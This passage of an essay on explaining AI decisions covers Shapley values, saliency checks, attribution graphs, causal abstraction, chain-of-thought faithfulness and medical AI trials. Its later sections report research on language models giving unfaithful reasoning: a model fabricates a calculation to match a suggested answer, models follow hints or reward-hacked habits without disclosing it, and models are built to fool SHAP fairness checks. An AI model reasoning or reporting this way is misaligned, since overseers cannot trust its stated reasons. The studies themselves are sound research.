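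Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice of Shapley value depends on the purpose. They trained a model on LendingClub loans to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by each kind of Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten of them, in order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. An applicant wants to know which changes would lower her predicted risk, and this ranking comes close to showing that, although she can't change some inputs, such as her age.

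The same researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They trained a model that tends to use a few genes from each correlated group and leave out the rest. This time the correlational ranking recovered more of the 40, because it also assigned importance to genes that the model had left out. That makes it useful for choosing which genes to test in the laboratory. It doesn't show that a highly ranked gene affects the response, since a gene can rank highly merely because its activity is correlated with that of a gene that affects the response.

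In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) find faults in both versions. In the version that uses correlations, the credits depend on how many copies of an input we count. Suppose Ruth's lender also records the name of her district, which always matches her postcode. Her contract's share of the credit drops from a half to a third, although the program hasn't changed. Two auditors who listed the inputs differently would get different figures for how much the postcode mattered.

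When we intervene, we run the model on inputs that never occur in practice, such as X₁ = 1 with X₂ = 0. The model learned nothing about such cases in training, and someone can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues report that Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against people in real cases but behaved fairly on the unrealistic combinations that a common version of SHAP uses, so the explanations made the models look fair. Cinà and colleagues mention the advice to keep such inputs out of SHAP calculations, but in the copied-input case, following it would remove the only evidence that the model ignores X₂.

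*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position and uses what we know about how the inputs affect one another in the world. If a clerk fills in X₂ by copying X₁, changing X₂ has no effect on X₁, and X₂ gets no credit. If the clerk instead fills in X₁ by copying X₂, changing X₂ changes X₁ and then the output, so X₂ gets 0.25. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to unite the correlational and interventional versions by splitting the Shapley value into parts.

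For explaining a decision, the interventional answer is right. The model would have given the same output whatever X₂ was, so X₂ is as irrelevant as John Jones's pills. The correlational figure measures how well X₂ predicts the output, as a barometer predicts a storm. That can matter a great deal to someone investigating discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index, and the correlational version still gave it credit because it varied with inputs such as waist size. If a protected characteristic gets credit in this way, investigators should examine the inputs that the model does use.

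Even credit assigned by intervening on a model's inputs describes only the model. For the pneumonia model, an accurate attribution would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but it would not show that asthma protects patients.

### Whether the methods track the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a simple way to detect a bad saliency method. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either working through the layers in turn or changing a single layer, and compared the maps before and after. Random weights contain nothing that the network learned, so a map that hardly changes can't be showing what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on the same images with shuffled labels.

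*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that depended on neither the network's weights nor its training data. This is easy to miss because a map that only traces the outlines of objects looks sensible whatever the network is doing.

The images may have contributed to the failures as much as the methods did. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the test's results depend on the task. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, and one network was trained to identify a shape and another to identify a digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted whichever object determined the label, and it passed the modified test. So the 2018 result shows that the method can produce uninformative maps, but not that it always does.

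Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes, and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomising the weights. HiT's maps therefore pass the check, but inaccurate maps can pass it too. If we reversed the ranking of pixels in an accurate map, the reversed map would change just as much when we randomised the weights, even though it ranked the least important pixels highest.

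A stricter test would compare an attribution map with the correct one, but nobody has the correct map for a real network. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful to the model. They also cite evidence that someone can manipulate a map to show almost anything while barely changing the prediction.

Sarpong and Commey cite a result by Bilodeau and colleagues, which they summarise as a proof that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements. They conclude that some disagreement between attributions is unavoidable, and that asking which of two attributions is correct usually means asking which requirements we prefer. They want researchers to report the choices behind each attribution, such as the baseline.

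That seems right about shares of credit, since nothing in the lender's program makes 0.5 the true share for Ruth's contract. But we can find out whether the program would approve her with a longer contract by running it, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

### Testing an explanation

Anyone who can run the model can test an explanation that cites its inputs:

1. State the claimed dependence as a prediction, including what stays the same. "Because your contract is short" becomes "with a long contract and the same postcode, the program would approve you".
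2. Change that input, leave the others alone, and run the model.
3. Compare the output with the prediction. Ruth's output stays at 1, so the explanation fails to show why the program rejected her rather than approving her.
4. Change inputs together. When both of Ruth's change, the output drops to 0, which shows that each fault was hiding the effect of the other.
5. Repeat the test on other inputs of the kind that the model will really meet.

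Nobody can try every joint change for a large model. Even twenty yes-or-no inputs have 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Testers can reasonably start with the inputs that the explanation cites and then add any that someone has reason to suspect, such as the postcode.

The lender could carry out the last step by searching past applications for people who resemble Ruth but have longer contracts or different postcodes. This guards against a model that behaves well only on artificial cases. But if X₁ and X₂ are always equal in real records, a model that uses X₁ and a model that uses X₂ give the same output for every real person. The lender can tell the two models apart only by testing an artificial input, with X₁ at 1 and X₂ at 0. The difference will matter if the two inputs ever stop matching, for instance because a clerk stops filling in one of the boxes.

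## Testing explanations from inside a model or in its own words

Two programs can give the same output for every input and still reach it differently. The program Ruth's lender uses might check her contract and her postcode separately, or first combine them into a single risk score. No change to her application would reveal which it does. Researchers who want to know how a network reaches its output therefore change what happens inside it while it runs.

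Each unit in a network passes on a number, its activation. Researchers can suppress an activation, for example by setting it to zero, or swap in the value it had on a different input. They let the rest of the network run as usual and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. A swap is like restoring a patient's prostaglandins while she still has aspirin in her body, because both change the suspected mediator and leave the original cause in place.

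The earlier change to h₁ in the small pneumonia network was a swap of this kind. It set h₁ to the value it would have if the patient with a fever and asthma did not have asthma, and the network then rated her high-risk. Swapping h₂ instead would change nothing, so in her case asthma affects the output only through h₁.

Large networks are harder to study because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns of activation that each correspond to one concept. They call these patterns features, though the word can also mean a model's inputs.

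### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. A language model is a network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from similar sentences, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital.

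To find out, the researchers used a second network they had trained to imitate most of Haiku's units with 30 million features. On average, only about 235 of these are active at each word or part of a word. The researchers labelled each feature by reading the texts that activate it. For example, they called a feature "Texas" if it responded to mentions of Texas. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the predicted word. The result is an attribution graph, which shares out credit as feature attribution does but also covers steps inside the model.

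After dropping the minor contributions and grouping similar features, the researchers had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". Another path ran from "capital" to "say a capital" and joined the first at "Austin". But the graph describes the second network, which might not work as Haiku does. The researchers therefore fixed their labels and groups, and then intervened on Haiku itself:

| Intervention | Result |
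|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | The "Texas" features weaken, the "say a capital" features hardly change, and Haiku names other state capitals. |
| Suppress the "capital" features | The "say a capital" features weaken, and the "Texas" features hardly change. |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Haiku continues with something other than a capital. |
| Suppress the "Texas" features and activate "California" features | Haiku answers "Sacramento". |

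The researchers found the "California" features by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Swapping in those features is the best evidence in the table, because it produced the capital of California, which we would not expect if Haiku had only memorised "Austin" as the answer for Dallas. Damaging part of the network is weaker evidence, because damage to almost any part might spoil the answer, just as almost any drug might have damaged the enzyme in Vane's test tubes.

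The swap doesn't show that the whole answer depends on the "Texas" step. The graph also contained direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", which suggests that Haiku also uses a memorised shortcut, like aspirin's other route in the invented model. Researchers could measure the shortcut by holding the "Texas" features at their usual level and replacing the "Dallas" features with "Oakland" ones. Any change in the probability of "Austin" would then have come by a route that bypasses "Texas".

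Suppression can also show how much a group of features contributes to a behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to score well with a flawed scoring program that favoured certain odd habits. When asked for a list of top law schools, the model added a reminder to call the emergency number 911 in 42% of its answers and a reminder to vote in 56%. After the researchers suppressed the features for the scoring program's flaws, these rates fell to 6% and 0% in a sample of 50 answers.

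These examples were chosen because they succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested the method more generally by comparing one feature's influence on another in the graph with the measured effect of suppressing the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. Predictions were fairly good for the next layer of the network but much worse many layers later, so a short step in a graph is more reliable than a long chain.

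Ameisen and colleagues usually tried an intervention at several layers and reported the largest effect. A successful swap shows that the features can control the answer, but the reported effect may exaggerate how much they normally contribute. According to Neuronpedia, a website for research on the insides of AI models, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

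### What the graph leaves out

A language model uses a process called attention to select which earlier words to draw on at each point. An attribution graph takes the result of this process as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for its correct answer traced "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)". It didn't explain why Haiku drew on that option rather than the other two, which is what anyone asking about the answer would want to know.

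The graph also leaves out whatever the second network fails to reproduce. The researchers mark these gaps as "error nodes", which affect other parts of the graph but have no explanation themselves. Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, but almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error node. The researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

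Third, the graph omits inactive features unless a researcher already suspects that a particular one is missing. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and the name of a famous person suppresses them. If Haiku invents a fact about someone whose name it recognises, part of the explanation is that these features didn't become active. Aspirin raised the same problem for Salmon's causal processes, because it works by preventing the body from making something.

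The second network can even give the right answers through different steps from the original model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied this kind of network, called a cross-layer transcoder, using a toy model whose workings were already known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still match the toy model's behaviour. The usual training method, which rewards explanations with few active features, can encourage this.

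That fault would hide intermediate steps, so it gives little reason to doubt the "Texas" step, which the swap confirmed in Haiku itself. It gives more reason to doubt the direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", which could be a real shortcut or a chain whose intermediate steps the second network has hidden.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

If we say that Haiku carries out the algorithm "find the state, then find its capital", we are claiming more than that the two give the same answers. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match its variables to parts of the network's activity so that corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. Setting the algorithm's "state" variable to California changes its answer to Sacramento, and making the matching change inside Haiku changes Haiku's answer to Sacramento too.

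*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task about four items. The correct output is "true" if the first two items match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Otherwise it is "false". One algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Given A, A, B, C, it finds that only the first pair matches, so it outputs "false". Now suppose we replace its result for the first pair with the result from another input, D, E, F, F, whose first pair doesn't match. Both results are then "no match", so the algorithm outputs "true".

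If the network works the same way, the matching swap should make it output "true" too. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and count how often the network agrees with the algorithm. They call this score interchange intervention accuracy.

To make the swap in a network, we need a rule for translating its activations into the algorithm's variables. Most researchers allow only linear rules, which amount to looking along particular directions in the space of activations. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and Sutter and colleagues prove that without some restriction, any network can be matched to any algorithm for its task. Their proof assumes that:

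- the possible inputs can be listed;
- every layer keeps all the information about the input;
- at every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output;
- the algorithm's steps can be fitted to the order of the layers;
- the network does the task correctly.

This is because the rule can work like a codebook. If every input produces a different pattern of activity, the codebook can label each pattern with the value the algorithm would have computed. To carry out a swap, we look up a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The match is then perfect, but only because the algorithm is built into the codebook. Van Fraassen's theory had a similar fault because it let any relation count as relevance, so the moons of Mars could explain a headache.

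Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the person who isn't the giver. With a complex enough translation rule, they matched this algorithm perfectly to language models whose weights were still random, and even to two small trained models that had never learned the task. Since these models couldn't do the task, the match doesn't show how they work.

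One reply is to allow only linear rules, for which the proof doesn't hold. This helps, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. So if a linear rule fails to match the algorithm, the network may still be using that algorithm.

Another reply, which Sutter and colleagues make themselves, is that their proof shows only that a perfect rule exists. Such a rule would be an extreme case of overfitting, and the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from a limited set of examples or that it would work on new ones. This reply only partly succeeds, because the rules in their experiments scored well on examples not used in training.

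Researchers learn more by asking how complex a rule must be to match a network to an algorithm. For the largest model in the experiments, a linear rule came close to a perfect match only after the model was fully trained, while complex rules worked from the start. Researchers can therefore try the same kind of rule on an untrained copy of the network, which serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. A match counts as evidence about the trained network only if the rule does clearly worse on the untrained one. Even then, another algorithm might match just as well, as Méloux and colleagues pointed out in 2025.

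The objection is weaker against the Dallas result. The researchers had trained their features to reproduce Haiku's activity, not to make the swap succeed, and had labelled them before intervening, so they couldn't have written the answer "Sacramento" into a codebook.

### Reasons that a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read this reasoning as an explanation of the answer, but it is itself an output of the model and may not describe what produced the answer. A model learns how to write a convincing argument from examples of good reasoning, and it can write one whether or not that argument led to the answer.

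Lindsey and colleagues found a case where Haiku's written calculation didn't match how it reached its answer. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly, by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5, Haiku became less likely to write 0.8. When they suggested a different answer, the written calculation led to that answer instead.

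On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, Haiku reached the correct answer whatever the researchers suggested. Both pieces of reasoning looked like ordinary arithmetic, so a reader couldn't have told from the text that Haiku had done the arithmetic in only one of them.

### Counting how often the reasoning credits a hint

Most experiments on written reasoning don't look inside the model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. He asked each question without a hint and then with one of six hints towards a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

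A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested. This happened in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. Young then used two methods to measure the share of these cases in which the reasoning credited the hint. In one, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three models judged the cases where it found none.

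| Model | Credited the hint, according to Sonnet 4 | Credited the hint, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
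| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under one judge and seventh under the other. For the professor hint, the keyword method gave 97.3% across all models and Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. The keyword method counts any mention of the professor, even in reasoning that cites the professor's opinion and then describes the answer as reached independently.

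In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues had used the same six types of hint and found much lower rates of acknowledgement, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the company serving DeepSeek-R1 may have updated it, so the difference doesn't show that the model became more candid.

How often a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint, so no single percentage describes how far that reasoning can be trusted. By Sonnet 4's count, the reasoning credited unauthorised access in 79.4% of cases, but the supposed earlier conversation in only 35.5%. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

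These percentages leave out how often a hint changes the answer. Hints changed about 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers and 22% of Seed-1.6-Flash's. Multiplying each figure by the share of those cases in which the reasoning didn't credit the hint gives about 14% of hinted runs for both models. Someone relying on the answers would be misled about equally often by either model, although Qwen credits the hint at a much higher rate in the table.

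The hint may not have caused some of the changed answers. A model that switches to a random wrong option will pick the suggested one about a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to reach the suggested answer by chance. It also counts only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

People who see only the final answer learn even less. Young used a rough keyword search and found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. He suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the answers may be too short to include it. Either way, a company that shows customers only the answer leaves out most of the evidence that a hint played a part.

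### Whether reasoning must mention the hint

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to consider option C more carefully, and the arguments it then writes for C produce the answer. The reasoning leaves out an early cause but reports a mediator. Similarly, if a patient's pain eased after she took aspirin, "her prostaglandins fell" is a true explanation even though it leaves out the aspirin.

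This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false report. But the hint is the only difference between the run that ended in B and the run that ended in C, so an account that leaves it out doesn't explain why the model answered C rather than B.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes that reasoning is faithful if the prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning, regardless of what that reasoning mentions. We could test this by giving a model a prompt that hints at an answer, together with the reasoning it wrote without the hint. If it still gives the suggested answer, the hint has bypassed the reasoning. This test holds the reasoning fixed, just as holding prostaglandins fixed lets us look for aspirin's other route.

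Young reports that Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, and a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Reasoning on a hard problem with many steps therefore deserves more trust than reasoning on a question the model could have answered at once.

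A model's later explanation of its answer can omit reasoning that affected the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into models' reasoning that told them to leave something out of the answer. One told the model to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. Such insertions changed the answers, but the models did not disclose this.

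Researchers at the companies that build these models have also been cautious. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that written reasoning can be very useful for spotting misbehaviour even if it isn't a complete account of what the model did. That is plausible, because a monitor who reads a plan to cheat has learned something even if the text leaves other things out. It is much riskier to treat the absence of such a plan as proof that nothing is wrong. In the 2025 experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues, some models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, yet their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs also have a significant chance of missing a dangerous process inside a model.

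### Testing a stated reason

Suppose a language model recommends sending a pneumonia patient home and explains that her oxygen level is normal. Her doctor can test this explanation by lowering the oxygen level in the record and running the model again. If the recommendation changes, it depends on the oxygen level, at least for patients much like this one. The test doesn't show the steps by which the oxygen level affected the recommendation.

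The doctor should also change things that the reasoning didn't mention, since testing only the stated reasons would miss any other influences. If the record includes a colleague's opinion that the patient can go home, she can delete it. If the model then recommends admission, the opinion had affected the recommendation, even though it wasn't among the written reasons.

Learning about the mechanism requires access to the model's activations. An engineer could find the features that respond to a low oxygen level in another patient's record and activate them while the model reads this patient's. If the model then recommends admission, those features can control the recommendation, as the "California" features controlled Haiku's answer. The engineer would have to repeat the test on other records before claiming that the model generally works this way.

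## Deciding when a decision can be relied on without an explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to do so. Some philosophers think we should likewise rely on an accurate AI program even if nobody can explain its decisions. Alex London gave a well-known version of this argument, about medicine, in 2019.

London contrasts medicine with engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge will hold because she knows nearly all the causes that matter, but doctors rarely have such complete knowledge. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, quote his remark that medicine's knowledge of underlying causes "is in its infancy". For example, psychiatrists have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century and are still unsure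 why it works. Doctors also make judgements they can't fully explain, such as how a drug will affect a patient who is older and sicker than the people in its trials. Requiring explanations from AI would therefore set a standard that doctors don't meet.

London adds that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed they were wrong. In London's view, choosing a less accurate program because we can understand how it works also puts patients at risk.

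He wants developers to specify the exact decision that a program is for, as a drug's label specifies the conditions it treats. They should then test the program against ordinary care, rather than rely only on its accuracy on old records, and keep checking it afterwards. The aspirin comparison depends on these conditions, which are much stricter than the slogan "accurate AI need not be explained" suggests.

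### What an accuracy test leaves out

In a trial of aspirin, researchers decide who takes the drug, so the difference in pain between the groups shows the drug's effect. In Pearl's notation, they estimate P(relief | do(aspirin)). This is causal knowledge, even if nobody in the trial knows that aspirin works by reducing prostaglandins. A test of a diagnostic program usually compares the program's outputs with recorded diagnoses. The test estimates P(disease | output), which is an association, like the one between a falling barometer and a storm.

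Aspirin's first prescribers had no randomised trials, but giving the drug and seeing pain ease soon afterwards was at least a rough experiment. Checking a program against old records is not an experiment, because the person checking changes nothing.

For making a diagnosis, an association is enough. A barometer is worth reading although it doesn't cause storms. But a patient benefits only if someone treats her differently because of the program's output, and an accuracy test doesn't measure that. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer. A radiologist working alone would find 8 of the cancers. The program would find 9, including 7 of her 8. The number they find together depends on how she uses it:

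| How the radiologist uses the program | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| She acts on anything that she or the program flags | 10 |
| She follows the program and ignores her own view | 9 |
| She acts only on what she can see herself | 8 |
| She looks only at scans the program flags, and acts only on what she can see | 7 |

The program is equally accurate in every row. In the last row, using it makes her worse.

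Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, warn that people tend to trust such algorithms too much. They were replying to a defence of opaque AI other than London's, but they also discuss aspirin. They point out that aspirin's mechanism is a fact of nature and stays the same, whereas how an algorithm works depends on us, and many algorithms change as they receive new data.

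A developer can deal with the first difference by not updating the program, although the patients and hospitals around it will still change. The second difference seems more important, because nobody in 1899 could have chosen a version of aspirin with a known mechanism, but a developer can often choose a model that people can read, as Caruana and his colleagues did for pneumonia. Anyone who offers an opaque program should therefore show that it performs better than a readable one.

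### Trials of AI tools

Researchers can test an AI tool as they would test a drug, by randomly assigning patients to care with or without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind in Swedish breast screening. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual reading by two radiologists. The program sorted scans into those to be read by one radiologist and those to be read by two, and it also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

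The trial mainly measured how many women developed an interval cancer, one found after a clear scan and before the next screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women and 93. This was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether AI screening was worse by more than a margin set in advance, and found that it wasn't. But chance could easily produce a difference of 11 women, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

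In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Radiologists also had fewer scans to read with AI.

These results support AI screening in the way a trial supports a drug whose mechanism nobody knows. They show what happened when Swedish clinics adopted the whole arrangement, including how radiologists responded to the program. They don't show why the program rated one scan as riskier than another, or whether the outcomes came from its sorting of the scans or its help with detection.

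Higher sensitivity also doesn't prove that the women were better off. Suppose ordinary screening finds 74 of every 100 cancers. A new system finds the same 74, plus 30 tumours that would never have made anyone ill. It has found 104 of 130, so its sensitivity is 80%, but its only effect is that 30 more women get treatment they don't need. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment. A trial would have to follow the women long enough to see whether the extra diagnoses prevented serious illness.

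Trials of other tools have had mixed results. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes one in which doctors who had an AI reading of patients' heart traces diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% without it. In another, a program that searched health records for signs of dementia didn't increase diagnoses by itself (10.3% with the program, 12.4% without it), but the rate rose to 15.4% when patients also answered questions about themselves. The review also describes a skin-cancer app that ranked melanomas above harmless lesions 96% of the time. Doctors investigated every lesion anyway, so the study couldn't show whether the app would improve care.

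A trial can also measure the wrong outcome. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it. The tool improved their answers, but the consultations were simulated, so the trial could not show whether it would help patients.

### Trusting a reliable process

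Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend a more general reason to believe a computer's results, which they call computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In Goldman's example, if a reliable espresso machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was just luck. Durán and Formanek say that a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable computer simulation produced it, even if she can't follow the simulation's steps, which are usually far too many for anyone to check.

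To decide whether a simulation is reliable, they look for four things:

1. Verification and validation: the program solves its equations correctly, and its results match measurements.
2. Robustness: models built in different ways give the same result.
3. A history of success: the methods behind the program have worked before.
4. Expert knowledge: people who know the subject have judged the program and its results.

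These sources of support don't count equally. Durán and Formanek regard expert judgement by itself as weak support because it can be idiosyncratic. They regard verification and validation as much stronger. Each source must also be reliable, which itself needs support, and they admit they can't say where this chain ends. That seems tolerable, since we can't say where it ends for a microscope either.

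In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, the defence that Véliz and colleagues were answering, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medical AI. They argue that explanation tools can't solve the problem of opacity, because the tools may be just as opaque as the programs they explain. This is too pessimistic, because we can test an explanation's predictions by changing the input and running the program again, without knowing how the tool arrived at the explanation. They also say that reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but later call transparency necessary for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. Véliz and colleagues reasonably ask how to reconcile these claims.

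A good test score isn't enough to make a program reliable. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs. Given a photograph of a criminal and one of someone with no conviction, it ranked the criminal higher about 95% of the time. Durán argues that this doesn't justify calling anyone a criminal, because who counts as one depends on laws and social conditions that a face doesn't reveal. He therefore wants evidence about a program's technical performance, its connection to established science, and whether it has survived scrutiny by other researchers and the public.

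Durán is surely right about the network, but his second kind of evidence provides some of what an explanation would. We distrust the network because we know something about what leads to a criminal conviction. Reliabilism may let us rely on the program's output without explaining it, but we still need causal knowledge of the subject it deals with.

We also need to know what an output means before we can rely on it, however accurate it is. Pierce and colleagues describe programs that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. A review of these programs found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the programs were described as using the same standard definition, but many left out the part of it that best predicts how the illness will develop, which is how much urine the patient produces.

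Even a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that correctly reports that a premature baby has a high risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors want to keep the baby safe, but one gives antibiotics at once and the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the program, and neither would necessarily change her mind if someone explained how it worked.

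### When conditions change

A program is reliable only for some range of cases, and Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that computational reliabilism doesn't say how to find that range. They describe a network that learned to imitate part of a detailed climate model. It was very accurate on cases like those in its training data, but failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 degrees, which was outside the range of that data. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh argues that it failed because it didn't represent the physical processes involved.

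Reliability can also vary from place to place. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its advice matched the local doctors' best judgement. The program's success in the United States gave those hospitals little reason to follow it, though the mismatch doesn't prove that it was wrong.

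Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that has learned to expect severe cancers in a district with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may overestimate the danger there, and some patients may have unnecessary surgery. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives more ordinary causes of such errors. A hospital may change its record-keeping software, or a celebrity's diagnosis may bring in many patients who would otherwise have stayed home.

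Updating the program can correct such errors but can also make it harder to know when to trust the program. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters the same symptoms before and after an update and gets two different diagnoses. The later one isn't necessarily better, because new training data sometimes makes a program less accurate. He also cites experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people working with a program did worse after an update, until they learned when to trust the new version.

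Hatherley objects to the rule that a doctor who disagrees with a program should follow whichever of them is more reliable, because which one is more reliable may depend on which patients we count. The program might do better across the whole country while the doctor does better with patients from her own town, or with one rare disease. The local record seems more relevant to the patient being treated, but it may cover too few cases to settle the matter.

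### What a mechanism adds

Pierce and colleagues sensibly argue that accuracy is usually enough to justify treating today's patient, but that researchers should keep looking for causal explanations because these will improve the care of later patients. They mention that citrus fruit saved sailors from scurvy before anyone knew why it worked. What happened later supports their case for seeking causes. In the nineteenth century, the Royal Navy replaced lemons with limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy broke out on its Arctic expedition of 1875. If the navy had known about vitamin C, it could have tested the limes before switching.

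Knowing aspirin's mechanism also helps explain why the drug can harm the stomach and why ibuprofen works as a substitute. We could use an AI program's mechanism similarly. If engineers found that a program relied on a label printed by one hospital's scanner, we would expect it to fail at a hospital with a different scanner, and we could test it there before it harmed any patients.

Knowing a drug's mechanism can't replace a trial, though. Rofecoxib's target was well understood, but a trial still found heart attacks that few people had expected. Knowing the mechanism is most useful for deciding what to test next.

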